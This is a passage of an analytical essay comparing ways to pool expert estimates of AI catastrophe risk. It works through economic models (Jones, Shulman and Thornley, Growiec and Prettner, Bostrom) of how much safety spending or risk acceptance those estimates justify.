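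Another objection is that the arithmetic mean depends on whether the decision-maker averages the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Both experts should double their odds, which moves their estimates to 0.2% and 66.7%, with an arithmetic mean of 33.4%. If the decision-maker instead averages first, getting 25.05%, and then doubles the odds, she gets 40.1%. In the running example, 33.4% favours Safeguards and 40.1% favours Halt. The geometric mean of odds gives 6% in either order.

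The worried expert gave the warning sign a higher probability than the sceptic did, so its appearance is also evidence that the worried expert has the right model. The decision-maker should now give that expert a weight of about 60% instead of 50%, which makes the weighted average of the updated estimates 40.1%. The arithmetic mean therefore handles new evidence correctly, as long as she updates the weights along with the estimates.

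Another weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that the answer depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the worried expert splits the 50% into 25% for extinction and 25% for loss of control, and the sceptic splits the 0.1% into 0.09% and 0.01%. Pooling the three outcomes (extinction, loss of control and neither) geometrically gives a 2.75% probability of catastrophe instead of 3.07%. The arithmetic mean is 25.05% either way.

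Comparisons on forecasting platforms have tended to favour the geometric mean of odds. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary forecasts, where people share most of their assumptions and the answers come in regularly, but it seems a weaker reason to use it here. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 shared their background material, but their disagreement about which precedents apply to AI looks more like a choice between two models. With their final medians of 0.12% and 20% as p, the arithmetic mean is 10.1%, which favours Safeguards, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which favours Continue.

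For a gap like this, the arithmetic mean is probably the better default, though a decision-maker could reasonably take the geometric mean of odds within each camp and then average across the camps. She might also think both camps are wrong and the truth lies somewhere between them, in which case there is no special reason to think 25.05% is right.

The weight given to each expert can matter as much as the formula for combining their estimates. If the sceptic's estimate is 0.1% and the worried expert's is 50%, Safeguards has the lowest expected loss under a weighted arithmetic mean when the worried expert's weight is between about 8% and 72%. Under a weighted geometric mean of odds, the range is about 54% to 92%. A decision-maker who prefers the arithmetic mean can therefore be quite unsure whom to trust and still know what to do. One who prefers the geometric mean of odds would choose Continue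 if she trusted both experts equally, but would switch to Safeguards if she trusted the worried expert only slightly more.

### Uncertainty about a chain of steps

The same problem can arise within one person's estimate if they get it by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. A well-known example is the six-step chain in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* adapts those steps and examines what happens when people are very unsure about each one.

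For the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk answered a survey. They estimated, for example, how likely it is that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI, and how likely it is that a misaligned system will disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if human-level AI arrives. The essay then uses a simulation that picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers together and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results are below 3%, and their geometric mean is 1.6%. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

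The result comes from multiplying probabilities. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. Suppose a chain has two steps, and people split evenly on each between 10% and 90%. The average answer for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking an answer at random for each step gives four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, much lower than 25%, but their mean is exactly 25%.

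An expected-value decision should use the mean of the estimates of p, because expected loss is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, Continue's expected loss is the average of 0.15 and 75, or about 37.6, the same as if p were known to be 25.05%. Using the median or the geometric mean does not generally give the correct expected loss.

In the essay's results, around 5% of the simulated risks were 50% or higher, and these alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall chance of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. One reader put the plain average of all the simulated risks at 9.65%. This is lower than 18.7% apparently because the averages behind the 18.7% figure were geometric means of odds. In the running example, someone who used 1.6% as p would choose Continue, and someone who used 9.65% would choose Safeguards.

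The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when so many places seem habitable. If a coin toss decided whether there are 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The mean is misleading there because the question is how likely the number is to be zero. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, however, has to include the dangerous worlds in proportion to their probability.

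The drop in the median risk also depends on how people set up the chain. If *survival* requires two things to go right, and people split evenly between 10% and 90% on each, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. The mean risk is 75%. Uncertainty here raises the median risk above the mean, so it isn't generally a reason for optimism.

The mean can also change if the answers to different steps are correlated. For two steps with probabilities x and y, the mean of the product is the product of the means plus their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If the people who say 90% to one question also say 90% to the other, the only products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The essay acknowledges that its method is fragile when steps are correlated. Such correlation seems quite likely for AI, since someone who expects alignment to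 be hard may also expect misaligned systems to be hard to contain.

The essay argues for looking beyond the average because dangerous and safe worlds call for different plans. It compares relying on a mean to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because the average person has slightly fewer than two. The comparison works if the decision-maker can find out which world she is in before she acts, and the essay recommends spending more on finding out. But if she has to choose now, a compromise may be the best choice. When p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, Safeguards is not the best option at either value, but it has the lowest expected loss.

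### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
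- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The risk is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of success, the risk is 65.6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Used as p, these three figures would favour Safeguards, Halt and Continue respectively.

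Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who considers the risk negligible has to be very confident in at least some of these stories. For instance, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight an 80% chance to get the risk down to 4%, the first switch point in the running example. This is a useful check on optimists, but it doesn't refute someone who has good reasons for such confidence.

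Their figure differs from p, however, because it covers a few thousand years and counts a ban on research as one of the ways to survive. In the running example, the decision-maker can choose a ban, so she shouldn't include the chance of one when she estimates the risk of continuing. Leaving out the ban (the "cultural plateau") and keeping 50% for each of the other three ways to survive doubles the risk to 12.5%.

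The list may also be incomplete. The philosopher Dung points to a world where many powerful AI systems are not aligned with humans but keep one another in check. If the list leaves out ways to survive, the model overestimates the risk. Chains like Carlsmith's may underestimate it, because they can leave out ways to be destroyed. Dung therefore proposes treating estimates from survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and estimates from destruction stories as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

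In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their approach to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. But people know the usual reasons from experience with many parties, and nobody has that kind of experience with extremely powerful AI.

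In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) tests how much an incomplete list of survival stories could change the risk estimate. Adding a fifth category for unknown survival stories, with a 50% chance of success, halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If that category contained four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the unknown stories, and so probably none for putting one on the overall risk.

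Grossi also argues that people may use aligned AI to oversee other AI, so a failure of alignment would remove some methods of oversight. Lowering oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25% raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.375%. This adjustment is open to challenge, since the original 50% was already meant to be oversight's chance of success after alignment had failed. The fall to 0.39% is also open to challenge, since it depends on giving every newly imagined story an even chance, however far-fetched. Still, all these figures come from someone who claims to know nothing about any of the stories, and they fall both above and below 4%.

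Grossi also raises what he calls option uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of an option. Suppose governments try to ban AI research, funding disappears, and AI becomes extremely powerful anyway by improving itself. People would then be less likely to oversee it successfully, because their methods would be older and weaker than if they had kept up the research. The running example assumes that Halt removes all of the risk. A halt that might fail in this way would need its own estimate of the risk, and pooling different people's values of p would not provide one.

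### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

The three quantities Lohn would have experts report come from Dempster–Shafer theory. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't from 100%. The gap between them is *ignorance*. Lohn illustrates this with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports an 80% belief in Mustard's guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, because an accusation from an unreliable witness isn't evidence either way. The plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

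Lohn then combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. Suppose first that neither has any ignorance, so the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence *against* catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives three quantities:

- Agreement that catastrophe will happen: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Agreement that it won't: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- Conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

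Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. It treats the experts as independent sources, and here it gives the same answer as multiplying their odds. This amounts to starting from a 50% chance of catastrophe and taking each expert's lower figure as fresh evidence against it. If both experts had instead started from 10%, their reports would be evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at 28%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point and on whether the experts are independent. AI experts mostly read the same papers and know one another's arguments,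 and Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for such cases.

The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If these stand for pure ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. The last column of the table applies the switch points to each result, treating belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest values of p. Lohn warns that treating them as bounds is not always valid when experts conflict, so the column is only a rough guide.

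| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Best options within the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% | Safeguards |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% | Continue or Safeguards |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | Safeguards or Halt |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% | Safeguards or Halt |
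| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% | Safeguards or Halt |

Ordinary pooling would have been less problematic in this case. The arithmetic mean of 15% and 20% is 17.5%, the geometric mean of odds is 17.4%, and both clearly favour Safeguards. For the experts at 0.1% and 50%, again with nothing assigned to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 0.1%, so the higher estimate has no effect. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 50.05%, which is nearly the original range. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange and varied results and that none of them is always preferable.

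The scheme is more helpful for finding out why people disagree. In Lohn's example, a sceptical group and a concerned group both assign 0.0005 to belief in catastrophe. The sceptics assign 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance, while the concerned group assigns 0.0015 to evidence against it and 0.998 to ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.1% for the sceptics and 0.0005 / 0.002 = 25% for the concerned group. Its plausibility is about 50% for the sceptics and 99.9% for the concerned group.

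If the groups did think this way, further argument about how AI might kill everyone would be mostly irrelevant. They would do better to examine the sceptics' reasons for expecting safety, such as the claim that society will have time to adapt. To find out, Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are quick to ask, but experts have had less practice at answering them than at giving probabilities, and the answers may be no more accurate.

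A decision-maker who has the answers still needs a way to choose. She can turn belief and ignorance back into one probability, but the method she uses can change the decision. With the concerned group's figures, splitting the ignorance evenly would turn 25%, which favours Safeguards, into almost 50%, which favours Halt. Alternatively, she can keep the whole range from belief to plausibility and use a decision rule that doesn't need a single value of p.

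## Expected value and the probabilities at which the best choice changes

Different ways of pooling the same estimates can give very different values of p, so it is often easier to start from the switch points and judge which side of them p is likely to be on. In the running example, the switch point between Continue and Safeguards is c / (e × L) = 3 / (0.5 × 150) = 4%, where c is the cost of the safeguards, e is the share of the risk they remove and L is the loss in a catastrophe. The switch point between Safeguards and Halt is (B − c) / ((1 − e) × L) = (30 − 3) / (0.5 × 150) = 36%, where B is the value of the benefits that a halt gives up.

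L and B depend on how much people value longer lives, higher incomes and future generations. Published models differ enough on L and B to move the switch points across most of the range of expert opinion, even though none of these inputs is a forecast of catastrophe.

### The value of a statistical life

The loss of 150 reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, so it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

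In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or look at choices people already make, such as buying smoke alarms or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

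If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). A whole life is worth about 118 years of GDP or 180 years of consumption per head, since people consume only part of GDP. The 150 in the running example lies between the two.

The method is less reliable for large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death might not be able to raise the $1 million that the same rate implies for a 10% risk. The figure also includes only what people would pay for their own survival, so it leaves out any value they place on humanity continuing after them.

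### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and uses the value of a statistical life to calculate how much of its income society should spend on making AI safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that this was the right amount.

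Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar of consumption. If s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, this condition is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones considers a value of 0.01 cautious. With that effectiveness, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share of GDP to spend on safety is also about 1.8%.

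The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In its main version, the risk arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP removes a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 8.3% of GDP every year if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1% and 23.2% if it is 2%. At 0.1% it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption.

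In this model, the best choice is to spend nothing on reducing the risk when it is below about 0.24%. Above that point, the best share of GDP to spend rises much more slowly than the risk. A fourfold increase in risk, from 0.5% to 2%, raises the share less than threefold. At a risk of 10%, the same equation gives a share of about 40%, so a twentyfold increase from 0.5% raises the share less than fivefold. This is because the cheapest reductions in risk come first and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

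However, these shares appear much too high by the model's own valuation of life. At a risk of 1%, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones values the remaining life at stake at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for people being ten years older when the risk arrives. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal before any safety spending, so the reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth only 0.4 years of GDP, about a quarter of its cost.

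The likely cause is that the equation includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost raises every risk in the results tenfold for the same level of spending:

| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
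| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 54% | 33% |

With the correction, the switch point is about 2.4%, fairly close to the 4% in the running example. The general pattern still holds, with the corrected share rising only fourfold as the risk rises from 5% to 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% would disagree about the size of a safety programme, but both would want a very large one. Disagreement matters most between people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of the switch point.

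Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the fraction of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), reporting for Stanford's business school.

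The simulation uses the same equation, so its results need the same correction. A rough recalculation suggests that most of the runs would then give zero, which would reverse the conclusion for risks between 0% and 2%. It would not reverse it for someone who put the risk at 10%, the median among AI researchers in 2024, if they expected that risk to arrive within about a decade. (Many of those researchers may have had a longer period in mind.)

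The value of life and the probability of catastrophe enter the equation only as a product, so halving the value of life to $5 million has the same effect as halving the risk. In Jones's results, either change lowers the best share from 15.8% to 8.3%. Adding one future generation, whose members each have twice as much life ahead of them as today's average American, triples the loss and divides the switch point by three. Someone who counts that generation and puts the risk at 1% should spend the same as someone who counts only the present population and puts the risk at 3%.

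### Cheap measures

Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable result for safety spending by looking at specific measures. They consider a package that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and would reduce the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the package would lower its probability over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cost-benefit calculation has four steps:

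1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

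The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package would pass even if future generations were given no weight. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

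The weakest input is the reduction in risk. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as the evidence shows, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. That claim is a judgement that no trial or historical record supports. But on their cautious assumptions the package would break even at a reduction of only 0.06 percentage points, so it would still pass if the true reduction were a third smaller than they claim.

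AI measures alone would need to reduce risk by much less to justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade were only 0.1%, the spending would have to remove about 1.5% of that risk, which a sceptical forecaster could easily think possible.

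In Jones's main version, by contrast, the first $10 billion removes only about one part in 9,000 of the risk, because he assumes a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it and the first dollars are not much more effective than later ones. These assumptions could be badly wrong for a neglected problem, where a small budget might pay for useful research that nobody has done. They could also be about right, or too generous, if early research leads nowhere. In slides on his model, Jones lists the evidence on the effectiveness of safety spending as an open question.

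The 4% switch point in the running example therefore applies to a programme that costs three years of GDP, not to safety spending in general. A programme that cost 0.003 years of GDP and removed 1% of the risk would have a switch point of 0.003 / (0.01 × 150) = 0.2%. Nearly everyone in the surveys should support such a programme if they believe it would work that well.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

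The switch point for Halt depends mainly on B, the value of AI if nothing goes wrong. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. A year of life for an average American is worth about six times annual consumption. At the start, using AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, against a gain of 10%. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

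How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. People should then keep using AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If it cuts the value to an eighth, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%.

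The result is also very sensitive to the annual risk. At 2% a year, using AI costs 12% of consumption from the first day, more than the 10% it adds, so people should not use it at all. The best choice changes at about 1.7% a year under all three assumptions about utility. With logarithmic utility, a small error in the annual risk could therefore make the difference between accepting a one in three chance of extinction and accepting none.

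In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, the economy grows permanently at 10% a year instead of 2%. The model also allows AI to halve mortality by improving medicine, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
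|---|---|---|
| About half (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Without the medical gains, the limits in the second and third rows are low because people who are already comfortable would benefit little from more consumption and could lose their lives. The benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

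Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and a 1% annual risk of death adds another 1%, for a total of 2%. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5%, which raises the value of the future by a third. That gain offsets a 25% chance of losing everything, since 75% × 4/3 = 1. This is why the last two limits in the table are close together despite the different assumptions about money.

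In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the limits. People with low incomes gain more from growth, so they might reasonably accept more risk than the rich. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones adds that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person, on whose behalf they would be gambling.

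### When the same p(doom) comes with different benefits

Growiec and Prettner add that two scenarios with similar risks can offer very different benefits. They break p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), that its goals are harmful from the start (p₃), and that goals which were good at first later go wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). The overall risk is:

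p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 19%, and the chance of the best outcome, in which AI takes over, stays friendly and produces enormous growth, is 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of failing in each of the other two ways, the risk is 15% and the chance of the best outcome is 65%. In these illustrations, the second scenario has a slightly lower risk and about ten times the chance of the best outcome.

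Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity should accept. If growth after a takeover is 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the limit is 45% under logarithmic utility. It falls to 0.28% when the value of an extra dollar declines somewhat faster, and to about 0.001% when doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. Jones's limit under the last assumption was 4.9%, more than 4,000 times as high.

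The difference comes mostly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which being alive would be no better than being dead. This makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption in the strictest case and about 430 in the middle case. Jones uses six, based on the prices people put on risks to their lives. The limits of 0.28% and 0.001% are therefore much harder to defend than Jones's, although the direction of the effect is the same in both models.

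Discounting can also produce strange results. Under logarithmic utility, with the same growth and discount rates, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. In the middle case, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. Many people would reject the 42-year trade outright, which is a reason to doubt a 3% discount rate when the survival of later generations is at stake.

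### People alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive will die of something. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the annual risk of death would be about 0.07%, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

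In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 2.9%, so x must be below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, people would live another 60 years instead of 40. The condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%. Adding better health or happiness would raise the limit. If life after superintelligence were both 20 years longer and twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

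The 97% limit depends on giving a year of life in the distant future as much weight as the coming year. At the 1% discount rate in Jones's growth model, the limit would be 69%, and at 3% it would be 44%. The limit falls less if additional centuries of life matter less than the first few decades. For example, it would be 83% if the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length.

A bigger problem is that the calculation compares launching now with never launching. If people could build a safer system in ten years, the loss from waiting would be ten years of ordinary deaths, far less than the loss from never building it. Bostrom models such delays separately and often finds that waiting is worthwhile when the initial risk is high. The 97% figure is therefore the risk below which launching would be better than a permanent ban, and he does not recommend accepting that much risk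 today.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects that the model counts only people alive now. Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, and Häggström thinks it reckless to publish the case for speed while leaving those generations for a later paper. He also argues that the model measures people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. Someone may care about humanity's future, or may not want to take a large risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% risk on those terms. He cites no survey, but the model doesn't provide evidence that people would accept a 97% risk.

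His other objection is about consent. Even if a gamble increases everyone's life expectancy, a company or government isn't necessarily entitled to take it on their behalf. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and similarly Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection would still apply if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, because an expected value calculation doesn't determine who is entitled to make the choice.

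In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall verdict would have to consider other factors. One reader complained that the paper's central assumption should have been more prominent and should not be the basis for society's decisions. The reply was that the assumption is in the title, which refers to "existing people", and that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis. That is a fair description of many governments, but if they do neglect future generations and foreigners, this may be a fault to correct, in which case society shouldn't treat it as a standard.

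### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that caused extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If so, extinction would be at least as bad as 10 million billion deaths, more than a million times the present population.

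If L in the running example rose in proportion, from 150 to about 190 million, the switch point between Continue and Safeguards would fall from 4% to about 1 in 31 million. The switch point between Safeguards and Halt would fall to about 1 in 3.5 million. Every group median in the surveys is far above both, so the disagreement among experts would no longer affect the choice, and all of them should favour Halt. (Whether a tiny probability of an enormous loss should have this much influence is a separate dispute.)

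Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minute reductions in risk. They could, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not support this, so Shulman and Thornley recommend basing policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policies based on the argument would, because governments have not yet taken many of the measures cost-benefit analysis already justifies.

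Their argument is about what democratic governments can and should do, and it doesn't show that future people matter less. Someone who gives future people full weight could accept the argument as practical advice and still think that a decision-maker who was free to choose should do much more.

Full weight on the future doesn't necessarily favour a halt either. The calculation above increased the loss from a catastrophe but left the loss from halting at 30, which ignores what future generations could lose from a permanent halt. Bostrom points out that superintelligence could help prevent wars and engineered pandemics, which also threaten survival. Suppose that never building it would lose 10% of the future's value. The loss of 3 from Safeguards would be negligible beside such amounts, so Safeguards would be better than Continue at any plausible p. But Halt would be better than Safeguards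 only if half of p exceeded 10%, that is, if p exceeded 20%.

The discount rate raises the same issue. A reader of the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that Jones ignores the main arguments against extinction and so massively overvalues options that risk it. Jones does test giving later generations more weight, for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once. Suppose doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. If the AI does not reduce mortality, the added weight lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, the added weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives.

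The 91% figure should offer little reassurance, because it depends on the assumption that people would never find another way to halve mortality. If they could do so within a century without taking the risk, waiting would lose only a small part of the benefit over a future that lasts thousands of years. The result still shows that concern for future generations can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it, depending on what those generations would lose without AI.

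### How far the values move the switch point

The growth and lifespan models all compare developing AI with never developing it, so their results are comparable. The last column checks a 10% risk, the latest median estimate among AI researchers, against each limit.

| Model and main assumption | Highest acceptable risk | Better choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, middle case | 0.28% | Never develop |
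| Jones, an extra dollar worth an eighth after consumption doubles | 1.9% | Never develop |
| Jones, an extra dollar worth a quarter | 4.9% | Never develop |
| Jones, an extra dollar worth a quarter, mortality halved | 29% | Develop |
| Bostrom, 20 more years of life | 33% | Develop |
| Jones, near-logarithmic utility | 35% | Develop |
| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic utility | 45% | Develop |
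| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | Develop |

Even without Growiec and Prettner's results, the limits range from 1.9% to 97%, a factor of about 50. The group medians in the surveys range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of about 65. The limit therefore varies with assumptions about values and benefits almost as much as the probability estimates vary between groups. Some of these assumptions are factual, such as how much AI would extend life, and others are about what people should care about.

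The models leave out the option of making AI safer, but we can apply their limits to the running example. Without Safeguards, Continue and Halt tie when 150p = B, so a limit of 4.9% corresponds to benefits worth about 7, and 29% to about 44. With Safeguards available again, Halt is the best option above 5.8% in the first case and above 54% in the second. The two cases differ only in whether AI will halve mortality.

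At a p of 10%, an adviser who expects AI to make people richer without extending their lives should therefore recommend Halt, while one who expects it to halve mortality should recommend Safeguards. They would recommend different options at any p between 5.8% and 54%, so a better forecast of catastrophe may not resolve their disagreement. Evidence about what AI can do for medicine might help resolve it.

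## Whether a small probability of an enormous loss should count

Counting future generations raised the loss from a catastrophe to about 190 million in the running example, and the switch points fell below one in a million. Someone who put p at one in a million should then choose Halt, with a loss of 30, over Safeguards at about 98 and Continue at 190. Many people suspect that a rule is flawed if such a small probability can determine the choice. Some critics extend this suspicion to AI risk in general, including estimates of 0.1% or 1%.

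### Pascal's mugging

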